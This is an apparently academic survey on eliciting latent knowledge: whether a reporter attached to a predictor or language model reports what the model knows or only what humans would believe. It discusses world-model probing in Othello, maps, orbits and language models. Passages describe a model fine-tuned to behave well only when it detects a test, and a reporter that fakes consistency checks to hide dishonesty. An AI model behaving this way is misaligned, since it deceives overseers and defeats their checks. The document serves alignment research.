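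Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if a model can detect signs that it is being tested, good behaviour in a finite set of tests does not establish how it will behave elsewhere. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one. According to the paper, telling such a model apart from one that behaves well everywhere would take information beyond the model's inputs and outputs.

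Theorem 5.2 doesn't rule out feedback based on a model's internals. If developers could read an agent's best guess from its activations, they could reward it for giving that guess as its answer, even when they didn't know the truth. Friedl and colleagues name such feedback as a direction for future work but offer no method for it.

### Whether training favours honesty anyway

The other way to get around the theorem is to rely on inductive bias. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which appeared two months after the theorems but does not respond to them, collects some evidence that networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit simpler functions first. If a language model already has a clear concept of the truth, "give the true answer" may be a simpler fit to the feedback than "give the true answer except where the evaluator would go wrong".

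Experiments by Burns and colleagues in 2023 offer some support. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models corrected some of their teachers' errors without seeing the right answers, but copied other errors. These results don't refute Theorem 5.1, because a strong model that departs from its teacher's predictable errors is not maximising its training reward. They suggest that real training can stop short of the optimum in a helpful way, but more thorough training might not preserve the benefit.

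*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also tests a way of steering what a model learns from bad feedback. Each training prompt describes how reliable the evaluator is, and after training the prompt describes an ideal evaluator. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was given one-digit addition problems with a proposed answer and had to say whether the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting it and *s* for accepting it, where *s* varied from 0.5 to 1.5 and represented how easily the evaluator was swayed.

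Models trained without the descriptions accepted wrong answers 47.9% of the time. When models were trained with accurate descriptions and then given a description of a strict evaluator, the rate fell to 21.6%. With randomly shuffled descriptions it was 47.6%, so the extra text alone did not help. In six of the nine runs the model learned to follow the description, and in the other three it remained about as agreeable as before.

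The model never saw the strictest description in training, so its training reward did not determine how it would respond, and most runs generalised well anyway. But the test was fairly easy. Honesty already earned more reward whenever *s* was below 1, so the model only had to extend a pattern in its training data. The researchers could also describe exactly what was wrong with their evaluator, whereas developers can't describe the particular bugs that their engineer misses. Developers could tell the model how skilled the engineer is and then ask for the verdict of a perfect one, but they would have to trust the model to work out what a perfect engineer would see, and to report it.

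## Do arguments about Bayes nets apply to neural networks?

The impossibility theorems use a diagram of named variables to describe what an agent knows. ARC's original analysis similarly uses Bayes nets, and it develops most of its arguments about honest and dishonest reporters for predictors of this form. A trained neural network has no named variables, so those arguments need checking before anyone applies them to a language model.

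### Two nets and a translation between them

In a Bayes net, each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node also has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. In a small net for the vault, arrows might run from "diamond on pedestal" and "picture over lens" to "camera shows diamond". Together the rules fix the probability of every complete description of the situation. You can easily draw one of these descriptions at random by starting with the nodes that have no arrows into them and using the rules to pick each value in turn, but reasoning backwards from an observation can be very hard because it means weighing every possible explanation.

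In Christiano and colleagues' test case, the predictor fixes the nodes for the earlier footage and the planned actions, computes the joint probabilities of all the other nodes, and reads off its forecast of the later footage. The person who labels the training examples has a different Bayes net and sees all the footage before answering.

Honest reporting then means mapping the predictor's net to the human's. Each node in the human's net should correspond to some function of the predictor's nodes. The direct translator applies these functions, then answers using the human nodes relevant to the question. The human simulator copies over only the footage and the actions, then infers the remaining nodes as the human would.

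Christiano and colleagues can't say in general what the translating functions should be, or even why they should exist, but they give one example where the functions are exact. The example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. Each kind of object is a particular pattern of cells, so a translator only has to look for the pattern. But it must store the whole pattern, and once patterns are large enough, this takes more space than the humans' rules about how objects behave, which makes the human simulator the simpler reporter.

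### A correlation that could expose the simulator

The two reporters' answers may also have different statistical patterns. In ARC's example, the vault stops the robber in 1% of situations and fakes the footage in another 1%, so the diamond appears safe about 2% of the time. Some plans have an innocent-looking feature, *X*, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this helps to corrupt the camera. Given *X*, it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and an independent 1% chance to a successful defence, so it predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. A human can notice *X* but doesn't see why it matters, and still puts the chance of tampering at 1%.

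Suppose the owner runs the predictor on many situations with *X* and asks the reporter about each. The direct translator passes on the predictor's figures. The human simulator sees safe-looking footage in half the cases, and a human would consider tampering and a successful defence equally good explanations for it. The simulator therefore reports tampering with probability

*P(human infers tampering | X, looks safe) × P(predictor expects it to look safe | X) ≈ 50% × 50% = 25%*

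and reports a successful defence equally often. It rarely reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage.

| Reporter, given *X* | Tampering | Successful defence | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

The 0.5% in the simulator's row is ARC's figure. If the human treats the two events as independent, the result is about half that, which makes the contrast slightly stronger.

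An owner could penalise reporters whose answers show this negative correlation, without anyone having to know whether tampering occurred in any particular case. Tampering and defence might really be negatively correlated, for instance if the vault has the resources for only one of them. Even then, the simulator's correlation will be more negative than the translator's whenever *X* makes the diamond look safe more often than the human expects.

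ARC's objection to its own proposal is that a bad reporter could fake the correlation. It would start with the simulator's answers, look for features like *X* where the check might catch it, and adjust its answers to cancel the pattern without changing the forecast footage. The right adjustment depends on which way the human is wrong, and finding that out seems to require running the enormous predictor many times. But a model of intermediate size might be good enough. If the human's net has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹²*N*, the reporter can run the intermediate model many times and still use less computation than a direct translator. It could even look more consistent than an honest reporter. ARC offers this only as a rough sketch, and thinks some other consistency check may still give honesty a large advantage.

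### ARC's defence of the simplification

Christiano and colleagues write that any model people actually train will reason more messily than a Bayes net, using heuristics, separate models for different situations, and perhaps some deduction or learning of its own. They defend using a Bayes net as a test case by arguing that a predictor *could* work by inference in one. Under ARC's worst-case rules, that possibility is enough to reject any method that fails on the test case.

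*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that realistic predictors probably do something like Bayes net inference among other things, and that the added mess won't make honest reporting easier. It might only delay failure, so that a method that works on Bayes nets with up to 10⁹ parameters would work on a messy model until it has 10¹².

But developers can learn little from the test case about whether a rejected method would fail on their particular language model, and a method that succeeded on every Bayes net might still fail on a transformer. Settling either question requires evidence about how trained networks store what they have learned.

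### Features without labels

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads these numbers and adds to them, and a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the numbers determine a probability for each possible next token. The design doesn't label any of these numbers as representing a particular thing, such as a diamond or a lens.

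A feature is a property that a network represents. If each feature had its own neuron, a network would look much like ARC's diagram, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A popular alternative, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that features correspond to directions in activation space, so a weighted sum of activations is enough to read a feature. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) describes this as one of three main hypotheses and cites strong evidence that networks encode some concepts in ways no weighted sum can read.

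A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. For example, three features can have directions 120° apart in a plane. When only the first is active, with strength 1, a reading along its direction gives 1, and readings along the other two give −½. The network can tolerate this interference if the features are seldom active together. But a reporter's reading for "tampering" may then be partly a reading of something else.

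### Belief states in the residual stream

In the closest test of whether transformers do Bayesian updating, researchers generate the data with a hidden Markov model, so they know its hidden causes exactly. A hidden Markov model is a simple chain-shaped Bayes net in which a system moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1, equally likely), and repeats. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point should at first consider all three places in the cycle equally likely. If they read a 0, there is a 2/3 chance that it was the fixed 0 and a 1/3 chance that it was the random digit. If the next digit is also 0, the first 0 must have been the random digit, and a 1 comes next.

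The reader's probabilities for the hidden states are called a belief state. If *η* is the current belief state, written as a row of numbers, then after token *x* Bayes' rule gives

*η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)*

where *T⁽ˣ⁾* contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state while emitting *x*, **1** is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A belief state can contain more than a forecast of the next token. Before reading anything, and again after reading 01, the reader should give even odds on the next digit. In the second case they also know that a 0 will follow it.

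Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token of a process with three hidden states. They used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in its residual stream to the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the three states. These probabilities, the correct belief states, form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the mapped activations reproduced it with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The map worked on the 80% of data left out of the regression, and it failed when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs. In a second process, distances between the network's representations matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

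These networks were trained only on such sequences. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same structure in six off-the-shelf language models, without training them further. They prompted each language model with 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which were newly designed and so unlikely to appear in the training data. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. They fitted a linear probe on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested it on the other 4,000. At the best layer, R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, while shuffled or random belief states gave very low values.

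A good fit doesn't prove that a model uses the information. In 2024, Shai and colleagues had not tested whether their networks contained anything like a circuit for Bayesian updating. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, a 2025 follow-up, interprets attention as moving information among belief states to build up the observed geometry. Balcells and colleagues then intervened in the part of the residual stream that their probes had identified. Inserting an unrelated belief state there made the predictions much worse, while inserting the appropriate one left them about as good as before. The models' predictions were well short of perfect. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models, was typically about as accurate as a rule that looks only at the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and process, the activations contained better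 forecasts than the model's output.

That last finding is encouraging for ELK because it shows that a network's activations can contain more information than its output reveals. But the researchers could compute the correct belief states and use them as labels for the regression, whereas the vault's owner has no labels for hidden tampering. Shai and colleagues also note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and they expect a network to represent the states of a minimal one. A person who thought about the process in terms of other hidden states would still need a translation, so ontology mismatch can arise even in this simple setting.

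Transformers may develop something like separate nodes. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained a transformer on a single stream of tokens that combined five independent processes (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026). Representing all five jointly would take 242 dimensions, while representing each separately would take only 10 in total. The trained network used about 10, with the processes in perpendicular subspaces. When the processes were not quite independent, networks still learned separate representations first and added dimensions later, although separate representations lose the correlations between processes. This matters for ARC's correlation check because, if a predictor represents tampering and defence separately, even a direct translator can miss a real connection between them within a single situation.

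All these processes are tiny. Researchers have also found the state of play in board games in a model's activations, but a full belief state for board games or natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. Any real model would have to compress it, and researchers don't yet know what information it would discard.

### "Early" and "fast" in a network of fixed depth

Several of ARC's proposals add a penalty to the reporter's training loss that is meant to be larger for the human simulator than for the translator. One version penalises slow reporters. A simulator must run inference through the human's whole net to answer a single question, while a translator may be able to look up what the predictor has already computed. ARC's counterexample is a predictor so large, with perhaps 10¹³ nodes, that looking things up takes longer than simulating the human. Harder training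 questions would help only if the translator could answer them with less computation than the simulator, and some, such as a question about an encrypted message, might be too hard for both.

Another version penalises reporters that depend on "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes late. The predictor can compute that a robber takes the diamond before it computes what the camera will show at the end, and a simulator needs that footage. In the counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, it is certain that no human will believe there was a theft, but not whether there will be one. A reporter that outputs "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so will answer before the honest reporter can, and may be wrong.

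These penalties can work only if a reporter's running time depends on how it finds its answer. An ordinary transformer passes every token through the same layers and does roughly the same amount of arithmetic whether the question is easy or hard. A reporter built this way takes as long to translate as to simulate, so penalising its time has no effect. ARC notes in its pseudocode that the penalty works only if the reporter's parameters control how long it runs. Developers could build a reporter with that ability, but they would have to add it deliberately.

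Layer number is an obvious but loose substitute for "upstream". In the second process that Shai and colleagues studied in 2024, no single layer contained the belief state, and they recovered it only by combining activations from all layers, so a reporter attached to one early layer would have missed it. The residual stream also carries early results forward, so a reporter attached to a late layer may still read something the network computed near the start.

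ARC's more precise version makes the reporter start from the random noise that determines hidden events in the predictor's forecast, and penalizes the reporter for everything it recomputes from that noise. An ordinary language model's only random choices are the tokens it outputs, so no separate noise determines whether something covers the lens.

### Finding any algorithm in any network

Even without labelled nodes, researchers can ask whether a network implements a particular algorithm. A common standard, causal abstraction, requires a map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables under which changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable.

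In one test, the model reads a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi and then describes Kristi giving something away. The model must name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names recur in the same order or in reverse. Researchers run the model on a second sentence with the other order, copy the activations that supposedly hold this variable into the first run, and check whether the answer switches to Kristi.

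Sutter and colleagues prove that this test means little if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that the network's layers lose no information about the input and that each layer can still lead to any output.

They also found such maps in practice. In language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, non-linear maps matched the names algorithm almost perfectly even when the models' weights were random. Non-linear maps also matched it in small trained models that couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model that could do the task. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. But the maps in these experiments passed on held-out sentences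 of the same kind, so testing on more such sentences is not enough protection.

The direct translator is also a map from a network's states to a set of meaningful variables, so the same problem affects ELK. If reporters can be arbitrarily complicated, one may pass every available check without reading anything the network uses. Christiano and colleagues anticipated this in 2021, writing that when familiar concepts are very complicated functions of a model's internals, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure researchers are looking for.

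Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test meaningful again, but this restriction is a kind of complexity penalty, and it assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly. Shai and colleagues describe a hand-built transformer that solves their second process perfectly without representing belief states linearly. In their experiments, gradient descent found the linear solution, which is encouraging for practical work but doesn't rule out the worst case.

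### What survives the change of formalism

The human simulator problem still applies to neural networks, because a human simulator would match human-written labels however the predictor worked inside. Translation may also be more complicated than simulation, but this is not certain. In the belief-state experiments, a linear map was enough for translation, though the processes were simple and the researchers already knew which variables to look for.

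The penalties on slow and downstream reporters do not transfer without a special architecture. ARC's counterexamples to them return if developers build one.

Another of its proposals, to penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors, suggests a useful experimental control. A reporter that translates a predictor's internal state should work only with that predictor, whereas a human simulator needs only the predicted footage. Researchers can similarly distrust any method that finds the structure they want in a network with random weights. The original penalty is still open to ARC's counterexample, in which a simulator memorises a few facts about its predictor and outputs nonsense whenever they don't hold, so that it appears to work with only that predictor.

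The correlation check transfers most easily to neural networks because it uses only a reporter's answers and its forecasts of what people will observe. But it needs a model that forecasts those observations better than people do, and a bad reporter could still fake the correlations.

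## Do models trained to predict sequences contain a world model that can be queried?

A base model is trained only to predict text, so researchers need experiments to find out whether it also tracks the events behind the text. A world model is internal structure that tracks the state of an environment and how that state changes. The belief-state experiments found something like a world model for processes with a handful of hidden states. Board games, street maps and planetary orbits are much larger worlds, but a program can still compute the right answer in each, so researchers can compare what a network represents with the truth.

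Discussions of this work often run four different findings together:

- A fact is decodable if a probe can read it off the network's activations.
- The network uses the fact if editing its internal record changes the output to match.
- The representation is coherent if it holds up across situations, so that two routes to the same place leave the network in the same state.
- The fact is readable without labels if someone can find it without already having the right answers to train a probe on.

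Only reading a model's internal state without labels resembles the problem the vault's owner faces. The other findings are evidence about whether the model contains anything for a reporter to translate.

### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a disc that closes off a line of the opponent's discs flips them. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds each square.

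In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for a version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they retrained the network without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on games it hadn't been trained on.

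They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, a two-layer probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. So the board was decodable, but a probe can pick up information that the network never uses.

The researchers tested this by editing the network's internal board. They took a partial game, chose one square, and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe read a different state for that square, leaving the list of moves unchanged. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting every illegal move it predicted and every legal one it missed. There were 2.68 errors per case without the edit and 0.12 with it. Since only the internal board had changed, the network must have been using it to predict moves.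 The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, which can't have appeared in its training data (0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the edit).

Probes that took a simple weighted sum of activations did badly at first, misreading at least 20% of squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got 99.6% right by probing for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is relative to the player about to move and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't combine the two. Adding a single direction to the activations could then flip a disc, and cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. This is a small, real case of ontology mismatch, because the information was there in a simple form but under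 a concept that earlier researchers hadn't tried.

An accuracy of 99.6% per square would still leave at least one error on about 23% of boards if the errors were independent. Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the correct board became readable. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves, so it probably had more than one way of finding legal moves.

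### A street map that doesn't fit together

Legal predictions are weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 on a board 1,000 rows high, where players may drop a disc into any of seven columns that isn't full. A model that picks a column at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

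In their main experiment, they represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes through it, many between the start and end points of real taxi rides. They then trained transformers to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. Some models were trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes perturbed to imitate traffic, and some on random walks.

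The researchers tested coherence with an idea from the theory of finite state machines. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the same continuations should be acceptable after both. If they reach different intersections, some continuation should be acceptable after only one of them, though it may take many turns for the difference to show. The table gives the scores as percentages.

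| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Treats the same state alike | Finds the continuations that separate different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | Nearly 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

A probe correctly identified the taxi's location in more than 90% of cases, but the models failed to treat most pairs of equivalent routes alike. The map the researchers drew from the random-walk model's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors don't explain this, because correct routes with errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

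The incoherence made the model trained on imitated traffic bad at handling detours. It normally produced a valid route 96% of the time, but only 4% of the time when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93% of the time with half its turns replaced. In Othello, the network trained on random games also passed the coherence tests and handled forced moves, while the one trained on championship games did neither. Varied training data, including moves that no sensible player would make, seems to produce a better world model than expert data.

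*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe, here a weighted sum of a transformer's internal features, predicts the latitude and longitude of Manhattan intersections almost perfectly (R² = 0.988). This settles little about whether the model contains a world model that can be queried, because a random network of the same design gives an R² of about 0.5 and the paper doesn't show that the trained network uses these coordinates. The paper does claim causal evidence for a separate feature, a "goal compass".

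### Orbits without gravity

A year after the taxi study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) whether a transformer that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained the model to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

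*F = G m₁m₂ / r²*

where *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the model to output the size of this force, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. On five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

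They also fine-tuned models on many small artificial tasks in which the right answer depended only on the true state of the world. A model that had organised its knowledge around that state should extrapolate in the same way from equivalent situations, but the orbit model didn't. Several kinds of network trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned these networks to output the board itself, the networks often got some squares wrong but recovered "enough of" the board to keep the set of legal moves correct.

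These results are compatible with the earlier edits, which tested how a trained network makes the predictions it was trained to make. Fine-tuning tests what the network reuses when it learns a new task. Answering an owner's questions is also a new task, so in that respect the fine-tuning result is better evidence of what would happen if developers trained a reporter.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the orbit model's failure to its inputs. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so at the start of training the model had no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds in the model's internal map, which makes it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force.

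Liu and colleagues instead trained a transformer on plain coordinates with added noise, in a simpler simulation. What it learned depended on how many earlier positions it received. When it received 100, a probe could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only two, the probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The first model resembles Kepler's description of orbits and the second resembles Newton's. The Keplerian model made better long-range predictions.

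So accurate prediction doesn't determine which concepts a network will use. It would be easier for a reporter to extract the force from the Newtonian network than from the Keplerian one, although the Keplerian network predicts better. Liu and colleagues rely on probes, which show which quantities can be decoded from the networks but not whether the networks compute with them. They also acknowledge that researchers must know what to look for before they can probe for it.

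### Language models

Ordinary language models have to extract the state of the world from prose. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests them on short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain, gives instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with an unfinished sentence about the contents of one box.

In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last word before the answer predicted the location of every mentioned object with less than 30% accuracy, where chance is about 12%. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence were nearly 90% accurate, where chance is 50%. The model apparently collected the facts about one box when the text required them, rather than keeping a running record of all seven. These probes were linear, so they could have missed a record stored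 in some other form, as the first Othello probes did.

After the model read an instruction to remove an object from a box, probes found a record of the removal at both the word for the object and the number of the box. Erasing the record at the object's word made the model list the object again, but erasing the one at the box number made no difference. So the model was relying on something like "the jar is gone", even though its activations also contained information about which box the jar had been in.

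This predicts that a model will wrongly drop an object from one box when the text says to remove it from another. Suppose the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. The hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B left it out in 84% of such cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the removal record at a single layer restored the hat in about 60% of the failures or slightly more. When a text removed an object and later put it back, CodeLlama-13B left it out 62% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 1%, so more capable models may avoid some of these mistakes.

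The taxi study found a similar unevenness in large language models from 2024. Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. The study also tested whether models accept the same further clues after two different sets of clues that leave the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test, and the best model scored 0.53.

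The evidence that language models represent geography and dates is weaker than it first appeared. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the locations of places and the dates of people and events from a language model's activations on their names. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a recheck of such results, finds that the scores for places within New York City don't show whether the model has a map of the city or the probes are using cues in the words. The evidence is stronger for the dates of films, songs and other entertainment, where the probes capture at least three-quarters of what simple cues leave unexplained.

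Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, raise the related problem that a probe may recover geography that was already in the input, because word co-occurrence counts contain a rough map of the world. They propose counting a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could have read it off the input. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that a non-linear probe can recover the coordinates of held-out places, and infers that the model has a coherent global map. The probe result shows that the coordinates can be decoded, and Sutter and colleagues' results with random networks are a reason to want controls. Causal tests are still scarce, and *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) notes that mechanistic work on spatial reasoning in language models remains limited.

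### Where the labels came from

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answers. A short program computes the Othello board from the moves, and Nanda and colleagues used it to label 3.5 million games. The orbit simulator supplies the forces, the street graph supplies the intersections, and a script keeps track of the boxes.

Because these labels are correct on every board, the human simulator problem never arises. A closer analogue of ELK would take labels from someone who misreads certain boards, then check whether the probe's output on those boards matches the actual position or the person's misreading. The edits to unreachable boards are somewhat encouraging, since directions learned from ordinary games kept their meaning on boards unlike any the probe had been trained on. But the researchers could confirm this only because they knew which moves should follow. A separate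 line of work searches for truth in activations without labels. With models of human text, researchers doing this also have to establish whose beliefs they have found.

### A patchwork may have no single answer

In describing the direct translator, ARC assumes that the predictor has one account of what is happening. A patchwork of heuristics may contain several. For example, when the text says to remove the hat from a box that doesn't contain it, CodeLlama's representation at the word "hat" implies that the hat is gone, while its information about the boxes could support the right answer, that the hat is still in another box. It isn't obvious which of these a reporter should translate.

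The record that the model uses fits ARC's informal criteria better, since they require a feature that lowers the loss by tracking the fact, but here that record gives the wrong answer. A reporter could read the unused record instead, but then the model's good predictions would no longer be evidence that the reporter's source is accurate. Tang and colleagues found that the unused record became harder to read with each further instruction, while the one the model used stayed fairly stable.

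A patchwork world model would also weaken checks that look for inconsistent answers. If the model's picture of the world is inconsistent, an honest reporter will fail these checks, and training it to pass them would push it towards reporting a more consistent picture than the model has.

One could defend ELK by arguing that it doesn't require a complete world model. ARC asks only about facts that affect what the model is predicting. A driver who can't draw a map of Manhattan may still know which street the car is on. CodeLlama's activations represented the box in question well, and the Othello networks kept the part of the board that determined the next moves. On this view, the heuristics mostly discard information that doesn't matter to the prediction, which ARC never expected a model to retain.

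This reply works best when the fact has consequences that the model must predict soon. Sensor tampering is designed to avoid such consequences. A real diamond and a flawless picture of one produce the same next frame, just as two Othello boards can allow the same next moves. A network that merges situations with the same immediate future would merge the diamond and the picture. ARC relies on varied training plans to make the network distinguish them, and the advantage of training on random walks over shortest routes suggests that this variety helps. Language models trained on human text get whatever variety its writers happened to supply.

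## Whose beliefs does a text predictor represent?

The vault's predictor forecasts footage from a camera, which records whatever light reaches its lens. A language model predicts what people will write, and people write what they believe or what they want others to believe. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes writing as a process in which a person with beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something, then puts it into words. The model receives only the words, so it predicts them better if it can infer the writer's beliefs, desires and intention.

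This makes ELK harder in one respect. A human simulator needs a model of how people form beliefs, and predicting text already requires one, so a reporter attached to a language model could reuse it with almost no extra work. In the vault, the reporter would have to build that model itself, and one could hope that this would take more work than translating the predictor's knowledge.

### A guard's log

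Suppose a base model is reading the log of a night guard who watches the SmartVault on a monitor. In the two latest entries, the guard reports that the monitor flickered at 23:04 and that a van left the loading bay at 23:06. All numbers in this example are invented.

Of the logs like this in the training data, 10% come from nights with a theft. Both entries appear in 50% of the logs from those nights, and in 0.05% of the others. Bayes' rule gives

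*P(theft | entries) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.0005 × 0.9) ≈ 0.99*

The next entry is the midnight check. The monitor shows a diamond whether or not there has been a theft, and there is a 95% chance that the guard believes it. Guards who believe it write "diamond in place" 98% of the time, and guards who have doubts still write it 10% of the time. So

*P(guard writes "diamond in place") = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.94*

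The model assigns a 99% probability to the diamond being gone and a 94% probability to the guard writing that it's there. It doesn't use the probability of a theft to calculate the second figure, so a model that didn't estimate the probability of a theft would predict the midnight entry just as well.

At 07:00 the day shift opens the vault and writes down what it finds. Language models are usually trained to minimise −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the words that came next. If the pedestal is empty, a model that gave this outcome its base rate of 10% has a loss of about 2.3 on the entry, while one that gave it 99% has a loss of about 0.01. The diamond's real location therefore affects the training loss, as ARC's criteria for knowledge require, but only because some logs continue until morning. If every log stopped at midnight, the model would only need to track what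 the guard believes.

### Many characters or one record of the truth?

On one view, a base model is a simulator. It can produce text in the voice of many characters who each have beliefs, but the network as a whole has no beliefs. Andreas illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia in which each article has a single author and lists ten statements that the author believes. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions.

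Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without labeling them by author. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with a type B author, and the rest only with type O. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time. Starting the network in the average state for type A articles made it produce type A statements 89% of the time. Andreas concludes that the network isn't an agent with a view of its own, although the right internal state can easily make it act like one of the authors.

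The experiment shows that a network can learn to represent authors without labels. It can't show whether the network would also represent the truth, because no article depends on which authors are right. The guard's log would have the same limitation if it always stopped at midnight.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot's character to the secret object in a game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start. A language model playing the same part need not commit to one, and any object that fits its answers so far is still possible. In the same way, the model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation. The paper doesn't claim that these characters are explicitly represented inside the network. But if the comparison holds, some questions about what a model "really" has in mind have no answer at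 the time someone asks them.

The rival view is that the characters share one general representation of truth. This would be an efficient way to store knowledge, because most people agree about most things, and even a liar or a fantasist usually describes a world where water is wet. A model can therefore keep one account of the world and record how each speaker departs from it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model trained only to predict text may still track truth as a means of predicting well. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and we track the truth in some domains because it helps.

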